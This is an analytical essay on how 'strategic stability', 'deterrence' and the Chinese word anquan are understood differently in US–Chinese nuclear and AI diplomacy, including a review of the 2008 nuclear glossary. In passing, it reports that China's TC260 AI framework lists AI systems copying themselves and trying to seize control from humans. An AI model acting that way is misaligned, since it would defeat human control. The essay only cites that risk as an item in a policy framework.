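China's government describes its nuclear modernisation as a contribution to "overall global strategic stability". In the narrow sense that could be true, because a force better able to survive an attack gives the other side less reason to strike first. But the new missiles may also push Washington to build more, so they could improve crisis stability while weakening arms race stability. Judging this would require figures that China does not publish. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that the white paper neither officially acknowledges the build-up nor explicitly explains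 the reasons for it.

### An illustration with interceptors

The following example shows why missile defence features so heavily in Chinese writing. It is illustrative, not an estimate of either country's forces, although outside analysts thought China had roughly 300 warheads around 2020, and the United States for years kept 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California.

Suppose that 10% of 300 warheads survive a first strike, leaving 30. Suppose also that the defender fires four interceptors at each incoming warhead, because any one may miss, and that every group of four succeeds. With 44 interceptors, the defender can stop 11 warheads, so 19 get through. With 120, it can stop all 30. The last two rows of the table show what the country that was struck would need to get 19 through again.

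| Case | Warheads before the strike | Survivors | Interceptors | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small defence | 300 | 30 (10%) | 44 | 11 | 19 |
| Larger defence | 300 | 30 (10%) | 120 | 30 | 0 |
| Larger defence, more warheads | 490 | 49 (10%) | 120 | 30 | 19 |
| Larger defence, better hiding | 300 | 49 (about 16%) | 120 | 30 | 19 |

The 76 extra interceptors cancel the retaliation completely, and restoring it takes 190 extra warheads if the survival rate stays at 10%. This is a small example of arms race instability. The country could do just as well by hiding its missiles better, so that about 16% survived instead of 10%, and an adversary might find that less alarming than 190 new warheads. But the change would also be harder to see by satellite, which would make it harder for an adversary to tell how much was enough.

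The larger defence also weakens crisis stability. If the country waits, the strike destroys 270 of its 300 warheads and interceptors stop the other 30. If it fires all 300 before the strike arrives, interceptors stop 30 and 270 get through. A government that has promised not to use nuclear weapons first should not fire before an attack has begun, but it might plan to launch as soon as its radars and satellites detect one. That plan would leave only minutes to rule out a false alarm. The 2025 white paper lists early warning, missile penetration, rapid response and survivability among the capabilities China is improving, and all four would help with the problem in the second row.

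In practice the defence would probably do worse than the second row shows. If each interceptor had an even chance of hitting, a group of four would miss one time in sixteen, and about two of the 30 warheads would get through on average. If 30 convincing decoys flew with the warheads, 120 interceptors could engage only half of the 60 objects, and about 15 real warheads would get through even if every group of four hit its target. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* cites experts who think that building more missiles and decoys is much cheaper than building defences against them. American officials can therefore argue that Chinese fears are exaggerated, but Chinese planners may reply that they cannot count on the interceptors failing.

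The calculation can show whether a given defence threatens a given retaliatory force, but not whether 19 warheads are enough to deter an attack. Li accepts that only the United States can answer that question. Submarine tracking and conventional strikes affect the calculation by lowering the 10%, but it leaves out their political effects, as well as Taiwan, American alliances, and Washington's attitude to Communist Party rule. Leaders who use "strategic stability" to mean those things would call the relationship unstable even if all 30 warheads got through.

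### Mutual vulnerability and its political price

Strategic stability in the narrow sense depends on mutual vulnerability. So an American president who says he wants strategic stability with China may appear to accept that China can destroy American cities and to promise not to try to change that.

Li describes two American camps. One holds that China's ability to retaliate is "a fact of life" that Washington has no choice about. Perkovich (2022) similarly argues in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability* that, for the foreseeable future, both governments will have the resources to keep each other's society vulnerable to nuclear destruction. The other camp says the United States cannot accept vulnerability and should reduce China's ability to retaliate. Strategists call this damage limitation, which includes intercepting missiles in flight and finding and destroying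 them before launch.

One American worry about acknowledging the fact of mutual nuclear vulnerability is the "stability–instability paradox". If both sides are certain that nuclear war would be suicidal, each may feel safer starting a conventional war, and China might then be bolder over Taiwan. An ally such as Japan might also wonder whether Washington would risk Los Angeles to defend it, although Los Angeles is at risk whether or not Washington acknowledges it. An administration that had accepted mutual vulnerability would also find it harder to ask Congress for weapons designed to escape it.

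That last consequence is much of what Chinese experts want. In Li's view, if the United States treated Chinese retaliation as a fact and gave up damage limitation against China, the two countries could have "asymmetric strategic stability": their arsenals would be unequal, but neither would have an incentive to strike. Acknowledgement without that restraint would be worth much less to Chinese experts.

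In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (2026), Robert Peters of the conservative Heritage Foundation argues that the United States should abandon mutual vulnerability altogether. He says it does not apply among three nuclear peers, since any two of them could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. He recommends more offensive options and missile defence. His argument gives Washington a reason to worry about China and Russia acting together, but it does not show that the United States could make itself safe from Chinese retaliation, which the "fact of life" camp doubts.

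Saalman (2011) notes in *China and the U.S. Nuclear Posture Review* that the United States had expressed a wish to enhance strategic stability with China. But it did not explicitly accept mutual vulnerability with China in its Nuclear Posture Reviews of 2010, 2018 or 2022, which set out its nuclear policy and forces. The Pentagon came close to accepting it in practice in its missile defence reviews of 2019 and 2022, where it said it would rely on deterrence against large Russian and Chinese missile attacks and keep its homeland interceptors for smaller threats such as North Korea.

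Golden Dome changed this. Guo Xiaobing, a Chinese security analyst cited by Li, observed that Washington had for the first time publicly aimed its strategic missile defences at peer or near-peer competitors. Li writes that, from a Chinese perspective, Washington had publicly abandoned strategic stability. In 2010, Chinese experts had told Saalman they doubted that American interest in arms control would survive a change of president. The same doubt would apply to any acknowledgement of vulnerability by a single administration.

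Li also finds it contradictory that the United States wants to discuss strategic stability while building systems that undermine it. One explanation he mentions is that the Americans who attend nuclear dialogues often favour strategic stability but cannot stop decision-makers from abandoning it. If he and Zhao are both right, the people each country sends to these meetings are more attached to the narrow sense of the term than their own government is.

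### The proposal of November 2021

Washington has not always been the side asking for talks. Li recalls that in 2001 the George W. Bush administration wanted strategic stability removed from the agenda of a US–Chinese arms control conference in Monterey, California, leaving subjects such as non-proliferation.

Twenty years later the Americans were the ones proposing it. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met by video in November 2021, a few months after researchers found hundreds of new missile silos in satellite images of China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to look at how to begin discussions on strategic stability. He cautioned that these would differ from the formal dialogue of the same name with Russia, which had a much longer history.

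Saalman, writing soon afterwards, saw reasons for Beijing to eventually accept strategic stability talks. Arms control negotiations are about limiting weapons, while these talks tend to be about how countries might use them, so China could take part without agreeing to limit anything. But talks with such a loose purpose were less likely to produce binding restraints.

China did not take up the offer in any regular form. The two governments held one official meeting on arms control, in November 2023, and China then declined to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Zhao reports that Chinese officials had made it increasingly clear that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues.

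Different meanings of "strategic stability" may have contributed to this. Sullivan was proposing talks about weapons, but to a Chinese leader the term described the state of the whole relationship, which American arms sales to Taiwan were upsetting. Still, there is no sign that Chinese diplomats misunderstood the proposal. They knew what the Americans wanted to discuss and were refusing to discuss it until Washington changed its behaviour on other issues.

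### The phrase both presidents adopted in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that appears in both countries' accounts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) adds only that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity", then covers aircraft, soybeans and beef.

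Xinhua's *China's top diplomat expounds on new vision of China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a definition by the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi. Constructive strategic stability should be "positive", with cooperation as the mainstay; "sound", with moderate competition; "constant", with manageable differences; and "enduring", with no conflict or war. None of the four parts mentions nuclear weapons. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents the phrase as the "new positioning" of the whole relationship, and according to a commentary from Fudan University, this kind of strategic stability relies mainly on constructive means, such as enlarging common interests.

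*China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, by Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the two governments' accounts of the summit. Liu thinks that in Washington "strategic stability" often implies reducing risks between rivals. Wang connected it with China's core interests, respect for each side's political system, and the three joint communiqués that have governed US–Chinese relations since the 1970s. Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship, but the White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan.

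Trump told reporters on the flight home that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi and got "a very positive response". Davenport (2026) points out in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* that Wang's statement did not mention nuclear arms control. The appearance of "strategic stability" in both accounts was not enough reason to assume that nuclear talks were about to begin.

The wording has continued to change. When Xi visited the United States in September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to build a constructive relationship of strategic stability* (2026) gave the basis for the relationship as "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The White House had not listed "respect" in May, and in Chinese diplomacy it usually includes respect for core interests. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin said they were committed to "maintaining strategic stability and international security",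 according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In the same statement they announced a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, so the phrase seemed much closer to its narrow meaning here. They set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals.

### Meaning or policy

The case for blaming vocabulary is fairly good. Both governments have endorsed "strategic stability", but one uses the phrase mainly for risk reduction and the other for the whole relationship. *Strategic stability needs a shared meaning* (2026), from China's state-run Beijing Review, makes the point in its headline. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) lists differing conceptions of strategic stability among the issues behind the nuclear competition, which he blames more on widening perception gaps than on deliberate design.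 He thinks each side often does not realise how threatening its policies look to the other, which suggests that explaining them could help.

But even a perfect translation would not close many of the perception gaps Zhao describes. Chinese analysts, he writes, judge how aggressive a nuclear strategy is by whether a country would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. They conclude that American damage limitation is part of preparing to fight a nuclear war. American officials disagree and call it a rational use of superior capabilities. Both sides use the term for the same activity but disagree about whether that activity is dangerous.

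Li's reductionists are the best evidence that policy matters more than terminology. They define strategic stability exactly as the Americans do, yet they are among the sharpest critics of American missile defence. Peters understands mutual vulnerability and wants to abandon it, so no glossary entry would resolve their disagreement.

Using Zhao's separate term, "political stability", for the broad Chinese sense would help only partly. It would make clear which subject a diplomat was proposing to discuss, and might have prevented some confusion in 2021 and again in 2026. American officials could then offer to discuss strategic stability now and political stability elsewhere, but Chinese officials could reply just as clearly that they would not discuss strategic stability without progress on political stability.

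A clear definition might not suit either government. Liu calls the outcome of the Beijing summit "a mutually useful ambiguity", since Trump could advertise deals and Xi could advertise a doctrine. If their officials had insisted on a single definition, the Americans would have had to decide whether it covered Taiwan, and the two presidents might have had no phrase to announce.

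## One Chinese word for safety and security

English has separate words for protection from accidents (safety) and protection from people who mean harm (security). The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. It applies to hard hats and bank vaults, and *guojia anquan* means "national security". Chinese also has a narrower word, *anbao* (安保), for guarding people and things against deliberate acts. It is short for *anquan baowei*, roughly "keeping safe and guarding".

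Russian also uses one word, *bezopasnost*, for both ideas, and a linguistic study, *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), describes the German and Chinese words as "similar-but-different" counterparts of the English ones. Chinese readers can usually tell from context which sense is meant, but a translator has to choose one English word, sometimes with little more than a title to go on.

### From he anquan to he anbao

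The scientists' 2008 glossary is a *Nuclear Security Glossary* in English, but its Chinese title uses *he anquan* (核安全), which can equally mean nuclear safety. Its Chinese catalogue entry, printed in the National Academy of Sciences edition, lists it under nuclear engineering and safety technology, although the terms it defines include "hegemonism" and "strategy of massive retaliation".

Calling it a glossary of *he anbao* would have been no better, because that term suggests guards and fences. The scientists were writing mainly about security between states, which is *anquan* in Chinese.

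Official speeches have caused translators similar trouble. In March 2014 Xi Jinping spoke at the Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague, one of a series of meetings on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. In Chinese it was called the *he anquan* summit. A Chinese vocabulary guide for learners of English prints part of the speech in both languages. Xi uses *anquan* five times in two sentences about China's precautions. The English version translates it once as "safety", once as "security" and once as "safeguards", and omits it twice. In nuclear diplomacy, "safeguards" normally means the inspections and accounting that check whether a country is diverting material to weapons, so an arms control specialist could easily think Xi was talking about those.

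Chinese law distinguishes safety from security. The 2017 Nuclear Safety Law (*he anquan fa*) is mostly about preventing accidents and limiting their effects. It also requires operators to protect nuclear facilities and materials against sabotage and theft. The law's term for this protection is *anquan baowei*, the long form of *anbao*.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, publishes safety standards and security guidance in separate series. The Chinese name of the security series uses *he anbao*, as does the Chinese name of the nuclear security training centre that China and the United States opened in Beijing in 2016.

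By 2022, the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* used the two terms together in a chapter heading, *he anquan yu anbao*, "nuclear safety and security". The chapter takes its definitions from the IAEA. Elsewhere, the glossary has an entry on certifying inspection equipment, which a country must do before foreign inspectors use their instruments at its sites. The equipment has to meet requirements for both *anquanxing* and *anbaoxing* (the suffix *-xing* turns each word into a property). For example, a host country would want to know that a detector could neither set off explosives (safety) nor record secrets (security).

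But the same glossary uses *anquan* to translate "positive security assurances", which are promises to help a non-nuclear country if it is attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. *Anbao* has therefore replaced *anquan* only where "security" means protection against thieves, saboteurs and intruders.

Mistakes occur even when a language has well-established, separate words for safety and security. French distinguishes *sûreté* (safety) from *sécurité* (security), but the French text of the glossary's entry on storing spent fuel attributes an IAEA safety guide to the agency's *Sécurité nucléaire* series.

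### A reactor accident and a theft

The IAEA defines nuclear safety as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and mitigating their consequences, to protect people and the environment from undue radiation risks. The loss of a reactor's cooling after an earthquake is a failure of safety, whereas an employee's theft of plutonium is a failure of security, even if nobody receives a dangerous dose.

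Safety engineers design a plant to withstand a "design basis accident", which they assume will happen. They can estimate how often a pump fails and install a second one as a backup. Someone planning to steal plutonium, however, can adapt to precautions and will look for whatever the designers overlooked, so past failure rates are a poor guide. One standard security precaution is the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised people who understand the work to be present to check that it is authorised. The rule makes it harder for a dishonest employee to act alone, but it would do little to help if a reactor lost cooling.

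Safety and security can also conflict. Firefighters want doors that open easily, while guards want them locked. Plant operators learn from each other's accidents if they publish the details, but publishing the weak points in a guard schedule helps thieves.

If an American official proposes an exchange of information on *he anquan*, the Chinese side might take it to mean "nuclear safety" and send reactor inspectors with accident reports. Or it might take it to mean "nuclear security", suspect the Americans of wanting to know how China guards its plutonium, and refuse. Using *he anbao* for nuclear security would easily remove that confusion.

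The two fields still have to work together, since a saboteur can cause a reactor accident. In 2022 the IAEA combined their vocabularies in one glossary, which TermCoord's *IAEA Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) describes as an effort to promote consistent usage.

### AI safety or AI security

Chinese writers on artificial intelligence have not settled on *anbao* in the same way. *Rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全) can mean AI safety, which mostly concerns AI systems doing harm through faults or by pursuing goals nobody intended. It can also mean AI security, which mostly concerns people attacking, stealing or abusing those systems. The English terms overlap more in AI than in the nuclear field. For example, many English-speaking researchers would count a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a weapon as a safety problem, even though the terrorist is acting deliberately.

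Translators have rendered *anquan* as both "security" and "safety". Stanford University's DigiChina project chose "security" in *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019), which traces public concern about AI's "security issues" from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Most English speakers would now call those worries AI safety. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) studies how governments come to treat AI as a security matter, but glosses *anquan* as "safety". In the Chinese policy texts it analyses, *anquan* appears less often than "artificial intelligence" (196 times against 371) but scores higher on one measure of how central a term is.

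The most important example is a framework from TC260, a standards committee formally responsible for cybersecurity, which the Carnegie Endowment calls China's most influential AI standards body. The committee titled its own English translation *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). Other translators used "security" for the same Chinese word, as in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark 2024), a law firm's summary for clients.

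The official English text switches from "security" to "safety" within a few lines, while the Chinese uses *anquan* throughout. The first principle calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" and equal emphasis on development and security, and the third aims to prevent "AI safety risks". One English heading uses both words, "Safety and security risks".

The list of risks is just as mixed. TC260 includes models that make things up, biased training data, and attackers who steal a model's parameters or plant a hidden way into it under "AI's inherent safety risks". The same category includes "supply chain security", meaning the danger that "certain countries" will use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. Later sections cover threats to "ideological security" and the possibility that AI systems will copy themselves and try to seize control from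 humans. An American AI safety researcher would recognise the fear of AI seizing control, but would probably be surprised to find American chip controls on the same list.

TC260 kept "safety" in the English title when it released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. This time the official document was bilingual, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European standards project in China. The new version gives developers recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang Chenglong, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily, reports that it also has a principle on preventing loss of control. The article calls the document a "safety" framework but links to an earlier report under a headline about a "security governance framework". Officials said the revision would promote a "safe, trustworthy and controllable"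 environment for AI development, China Daily reported.

Translating a single Chinese title can require both English words. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, of a Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025. *Anquan* appears twice in the standard's Chinese title. The translators rendered it first as "security", in "Cybersecurity Technology", and then as "safety", in "Basic Safety Requirements", and no better choice is obvious.

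The distinction between safety and security can disappear when English is translated into Chinese. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to emphasise national security and criminal misuse. The usual Chinese translation of both names is *rengong zhineng anquan yanjiusuo*. Xingyu Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, opens his paper *Not All anquan Is the Same* (2026) with this case, and leaves both names in English even in his Chinese text.

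### One sentence in two translations

TC260's 2024 framework describes "effectively preventing and defusing AI safety risks" as its starting point and ultimate goal. The Chinese for "AI safety risks", *rengong zhineng anquan fengxian*, can also mean "AI security risks".

If the word is translated as "safety", the sentence suggests a policy of testing models before release, reporting failures and finding out why a system behaves as it does. The results would matter to other countries, because a fault that Chinese engineers find may also exist in American models. An American official might respond by proposing that the two countries compare tests.

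Translated as "security", it suggests protecting Chinese models from theft, checking suppliers and relying less on foreign chips. The most likely adversary would be the United States. The same official might conclude that China had announced a national security programme, and that comparing tests would show a rival where American systems were weak.

The rest of the document supports both readings. TC260 wants developers to keep making their systems easier to explain and countries to share good practice. It also asks developers to watch the security of their chip supplies and says anyone providing AI models abroad should comply with export controls. "Safety" is a defensible translation, and may have appealed to a committee that wanted to promote international cooperation. But the title could mislead foreign readers, because what China means by AI safety only partly matches what Western researchers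 mean by it.

If Chinese delegates raised export controls on chips in a meeting on AI safety, the Americans might think they were changing the subject, even though the topic falls within TC260's definition. A note on *anquan* could explain why the Chinese delegates had raised the controls, though the two governments would still disagree about them.

### Whether to separate the words

Xingyu Zhao thinks the ambiguity does harm in engineering, and wants Chinese authors to use *anbao* for security and keep *anquan* for safety. He borrows a rule of thumb from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that safety is about the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security is about the harm its surroundings may do to it.

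Xingyu Zhao's main example is a self-driving car. The manufacturer argues that it has dealt with every hazard it identified. An attacker then bypasses the check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road. This begins as a security problem but invalidates the argument that the car is safe. Zhao argues that if the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards was complete, and not how the company protects its updates.

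The example is plausible but hypothetical, and he describes no real accident caused by the shared word. A competent reviewer could ask about hackers in any language. His better point is that a form with a single box for *anquan* risks will not record which kind an engineer found, even if the engineer understood the difference.

Xingyu Zhao answers three objections. The first, and in his view the strongest, is that *anquan* is already in the names of laws, standards and university courses. He would leave those names alone and use *anbao* only in new writing, with a note at first use. The second is that *anbao* does not sound like a computing term, and he replies that "firewall" was once an architectural term. The third is that safety and security are too closely connected to be worth separating. He replies that doctors distinguish causes from symptoms even though the two are connected. The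 car example supports this objection as well as his own case, since passengers need working brakes whether a fault or a hacker threatens them.

A single broad word has some practical advantages. TC260 can put accidents and attacks in one framework without first deciding where misuse belongs, and the same company often has to deal with both. Xingyu Zhao himself accepts that context may make up for the ambiguity within a single field. He expects more trouble where specialists from several fields work together, as they do in diplomacy.

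His proposal would help engineers more than diplomats, however. It separates safety from the protection of systems against attack, but much of the suspicion between Washington and Beijing concerns national security, which would presumably still be called *guojia anquan*. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warning that "AI security" should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI and scientific exchange as security matters. A shift from safety to national security can be especially easy to miss in Chinese, because both can be called *anquan*.

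Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whose views the same newsletter summarises, wants the two countries to discuss terminology and frameworks for classifying risks. She also warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. In that situation, a Chinese official who reported an *anquan shijian* to Washington could mean a safety incident or a security incident, and an interpreter would have to guess. It would be safer to agree beforehand that such messages must state whether the sender believes the cause was an accident or an attack, or does not yet know.

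## The English–Chinese nuclear glossary of 2008

In April 2006 the two groups of scientists agreed to write a joint, unclassified glossary. Lu and Tian set a fairly modest goal for it in their preface. Chinese and English speakers should agree on what a term means in both languages. Where they cannot agree, each should know how the other uses the term and that it may be ambiguous. The scientists largely achieved this for terms about weapons, materials and inspections, but much less so for *weishe* and "strategic stability", which have caused most of the trouble.

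### How the scientists made it

The Chinese side drew up the first list of terms. The two working groups went through it by e-mail, met in Beijing in September 2006 and March 2007, and sent a draft to reviewers in both countries. They settled the final terms, definitions and references in November 2007.

Ming-Shih Lu, who had retired from Brookhaven National Laboratory, chaired the five American members, and Tian Dongfeng of the China Academy of Engineering Physics chaired the ten Chinese members. Each team had a veteran of its country's weapons programme as technical guide. Richard Garwin, who had designed the device for the first full-scale American hydrogen bomb test, guided the American team, and Hu Side, a former head of Tian's academy, guided the Chinese team. Eight of the ten Chinese members worked at the academy or at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics.

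The make-up of the Chinese team probably affected the result since, according to Li Bin, nuclear scientists used *weishe* more narrowly than most of the PLA did. The PLA gave its views mainly during the Chinese review, which Qian Shaojun of its General Armament Department supervised.

The US Department of Energy paid for the American work through its National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads. The definitions bind neither government, and the National Academy of Sciences edition carries the usual notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the sponsor's views.

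The imprint of the Chinese edition gives April 2008 as the publication date and lists a first run of 2,000 copies, printed in Mianyang, Sichuan province. An earthquake devastated the province that May and delayed publication by two months, according to Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009). The National Academies presented the glossary on 20 November. The two groups also put it online, where they planned to add terms and corrections while keeping the original version visible.

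### Three classes of terms

The book lists every entry twice, once in English alphabetical order and once by Chinese pronunciation. An index sorts the terms into eight subject areas. Only 50 of the roughly 1,000 terms come under "nuclear strategy". Far more deal with warhead parts, centrifuges, reactors, nuclear tests and inspections.

Lu and Tian describe three classes of terms. Most, such as "second-generation nuclear weapon," are simply listed beside their Chinese equivalents, because the scientists readily agreed on a translation and saw little risk of misunderstanding. Terms in the second class have a single meaning in one language but several possible equivalents in the other, so the scientists wrote a common definition in both languages. Terms in the third class have several meanings even within one language. For these, the scientists usually agreed on one translation and then listed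 the meanings a reader might come across.

The National Academies had planned to define about 100 terms, but about 165 entries in the English half have a definition or an explanatory note.

The entry for "strategic defence" (*zhanlüe fangyu*) shows how useful the third class can be. Its first definition, from a Chinese military textbook, describes a stage of war in which the weaker side holds off an attacker, saves its strength and prepares to go on the offensive. The second is the ability to defeat an enemy's strategic forces, mainly its long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. An American who asked about China's plans for strategic defence would probably mean missile defence, but a Chinese officer trained on that textbook might answer with a theory of how to win a long war. If either had read the entry, they could ask which meaning was intended.

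The glossary gives four definitions of "nuclear weapon." The first, which the scientists adapted from a Chinese military encyclopedia, allows both a narrow and a broad sense. NATO's definition covers the complete explosive assembly, while Russia's also includes the means of delivering and controlling it. Inspectors counting the nuclear weapons at a base would need to know whether to count the missiles too.

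The scientists also separated two ideas that are often both called *anquan*. They defined nuclear weapon safety (*anquanxing*) as avoiding accidents caused by mishandling, ageing or faults, and nuclear weapon security (*bao'anxing*, the syllables of *anbao* reversed) as preventing unauthorised use. Gaps like these were fairly easy to close because neither government had much to lose by admitting that a word had two meanings.

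One weakness of the format is that the entries do not show which class a term belongs to. When two terms appear side by side without a definition, the reader has to assume that the scientists saw no problem, though they may have seen one and been unable to agree on what to write.

### Sources and labels

For definitions, the scientists preferred international documents, then official government documents, then works by reputable organisations and standard reference books. This worked well for inspections, because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published a glossary of its safeguards terms.

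Nuclear strategy has few international documents of that kind. The scientists took their definition of "deterrence" from the Pentagon's military dictionary, but for most related terms they had to use sources lower in their order of preference. They took their definitions of "compellence" from Schelling, "nuclear deterrence" from a 1989 reference book by Sheikh Ali, "minimum deterrence" from a 1994 paper by Peter Gizewski for a Canadian research centre, and "dissuasion" from a 2005 article by the American scholar David Yost. All of these sources are Western. The scientists used Chinese military textbooks mainly to define terms from China's own military thought, such as active defence.

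A source note follows each definition. "From" means the wording is identical to the source, and "Modified from" means the scientists changed it. The labels let a reader check, for example, whether a definition is really the Pentagon's. But the wording can be identical only in the language of the source, or in both languages if the source is bilingual, and "Modified from" doesn't show what changed.

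Even the label "From" is not entirely reliable. The entry on "fissionable material" quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency in both languages, but the English gives uranium-236 as an example where the Chinese gives uranium-238. Both isotopes fit the definition, so the slip is harmless, but some of the differences in the strategy entries matter more.

### Deterrence and related terms

The table compares the main strategy entries, with page numbers from the English half of the book.

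| Term and page | Chinese term | Content of the entry | Source | Do the two texts agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compellence, 9 | *weibi* | One definition, with a note and a quotation | Schelling; an article on Libya for the note | Yes, with two clarifications in Chinese |
| Deterrence, 16 | *weishe* | One definition | Pentagon dictionary | Yes |
| Dissuasion, 17 | *quanzu* | One definition and a note | Yost for the definition | No |
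| Limited deterrence, 33–34 | *youxian weishe* | No agreed definition; three notes | Western and Chinese works | Yes |
| Minimum deterrence, 36 | *zuidi heweishe* | One definition | Gizewski | Not quite |
| No first use, 41 | *bu shouxian shiyong hewuqi* | Pair only | None | Yes, as a translation |
| Nuclear deterrence, 42 | *heweishe* | One definition and a broader note | Ali; an American academy report for the note | Yes |
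| Strategic stability, 71 | *zhanlüe wendingxing* | Pair only | None | Yes, as a translation |

The glossary pairs deterrence (*weishe*), which prevents an adversary from acting, with compellence (*weibi*), which forces one to act. The Chinese text is slightly easier to follow than Schelling's original. He wrote that compellence involves an action that stops only if the opponent responds, and the translators added in brackets that the action is "threatening" and the response "conciliatory".

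The entries are less helpful to someone reading a Chinese military text. They explain *weishe* as a translation of "deterrence", but PLA authors often use the word more broadly. The 2001 Chinese edition of Peng and Yao's textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, shows this broader meaning, and the glossary teams cited it for "active defence" but not for *weishe*. They could have put *weishe* in their third class and listed two meanings, as they did for "strategic defence".

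Lu and Tian do not explain this choice. The order of preferred sources may partly explain it, since the Pentagon's dictionary was an official document and the textbook was not. The Chinese scientists may also have been recording the word as they used it, or they may have been reluctant to print a definition that made Chinese *weishe* sound like the nuclear coercion their government condemned. An American who looked up *weishe* in the glossary before reading a PLA textbook would have become more confident of the wrong meaning.

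"Coercion" has no entry of its own and appears only in "anti-coercion alarm", a hidden warning device for guards. The alarm's Chinese name contains *xiepo*, the word that the PLA's 2020 textbook uses for the coercive function of *weishe*. The glossary omits *weipo*, which Rice also found in Chinese writing on compellence. It is therefore more useful for translating American strategic theory into Chinese than Chinese theory into English.

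The English and Chinese definitions of "dissuasion" differ. In English it means "to persuade other powers to refrain from initiating a competition in military capabilities". In Chinese it means persuading other major powers to give up competing *with the United States*, which suggests that the competition has already begun. The entry presents dissuasion as current American thinking, so English and Chinese readers would understand American policy differently. A note adds that the French *dissuasion* essentially means deterrence, which is a useful warning for talks that include France.

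The difference between the two definitions of "minimum deterrence" is smaller. In English, Gizewski's definition calls for "the fewest number of nuclear weapons possible". The Chinese definition refers to threatening to *use* the fewest weapons. A country with 2,000 warheads that threatened to fire only ten could meet the Chinese definition, but hardly the English one. This may just be a loose translation. But as China's arsenal grows, it matters whether "minimum" limits the number of warheads a country owns or only the number it threatens to use.

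The scientists handled "limited deterrence" more openly. They wrote that some scholars use the term but disagree about its meaning, and gave two descriptions. In one, a country needs enough capability to hurt its opponent at every stage of an escalating nuclear war, so that the opponent cannot win. The other is France's nuclear force. The first description comes from a 1995 article by Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist and a member of the American team. His article was about Chinese strategists, some of whom he thought were moving towards this kind of deterrence. The entry leaves that out, so it records the disagreement over the term but not the more sensitive question of whether the description fits China.

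The English and Chinese definitions of "nuclear deterrence" agree. The main definition is strict, but a note from a 1997 report by the American scientists' committee broadens it in principle, even to non-military assaults on a country's vital interests. "Extended nuclear deterrence" also has a narrow sense and a broad one, and the broad one includes threatening nuclear retaliation for a conventional attack on one's own country or an ally. A Chinese reader could therefore learn from the glossary exactly which American policy was incompatible with China's pledge, though a glossary could do little more than record that disagreement accurately.

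### No first use and China's strategy

Although the scientists left "no-first-use" undefined, they included China's pledge in a longer entry on "self-defensive nuclear strategy", the official name for Chinese nuclear policy. They adapted the entry from the government's 2006 defence white paper. It includes China's promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances" and not to threaten countries that have no nuclear weapons, as well as its aim of a "lean and effective" force. Physics Today described the term as China's name for its no-first-use policy, but the entry also covers the kind of force China should build.

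The Chinese text of this entry is more informative than the English. In English, the strategy's fundamental goal is "deterring" nuclear attacks and threats, and China maintains a "credible nuclear deterrent force". The Chinese uses two different words. The word for the goal is *ezhi*, to check or contain, which the scientists also chose to translate the American Cold War policy of "containment". *Weishe* appears only at the end, where China maintains the "strategic *weishe* role" of its nuclear forces. The Chinese has no equivalent of "credible".

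The 2020 textbook also uses *ezhi* for the preventive function of *weishe*, as opposed to the coercive one. The white paper thus stated the goal of China's nuclear strategy in the narrower term. This is modest evidence that China's nuclear policy is less ambitious than PLA theory, but the distinction is lost in the English translation. The same passage promises the "security" of Chinese weapons in English and their *anquanxing* in Chinese, which means "safety" by the glossary's definitions.

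The scientists prevented one likely confusion by giving "first use" and "first strike" separate Chinese terms, *shouxian shiyong* and *diyici he daji*. The glossary defines a first strike both in the strict sense and, more loosely, as an initial attack on the victim's strategic nuclear forces.

The glossary's definition of "self-defensive nuclear counterattack" is less careful. The English version describes a counterattack launched after absorbing an opponent's "first nuclear attack", but the Chinese version uses *diyici he daji*, the term for a first strike. Read strictly, the Chinese definition would have China retaliate after an attack that had destroyed most of its ability to do so. The intended meaning is clear enough from context, but a treaty would need more precise wording.

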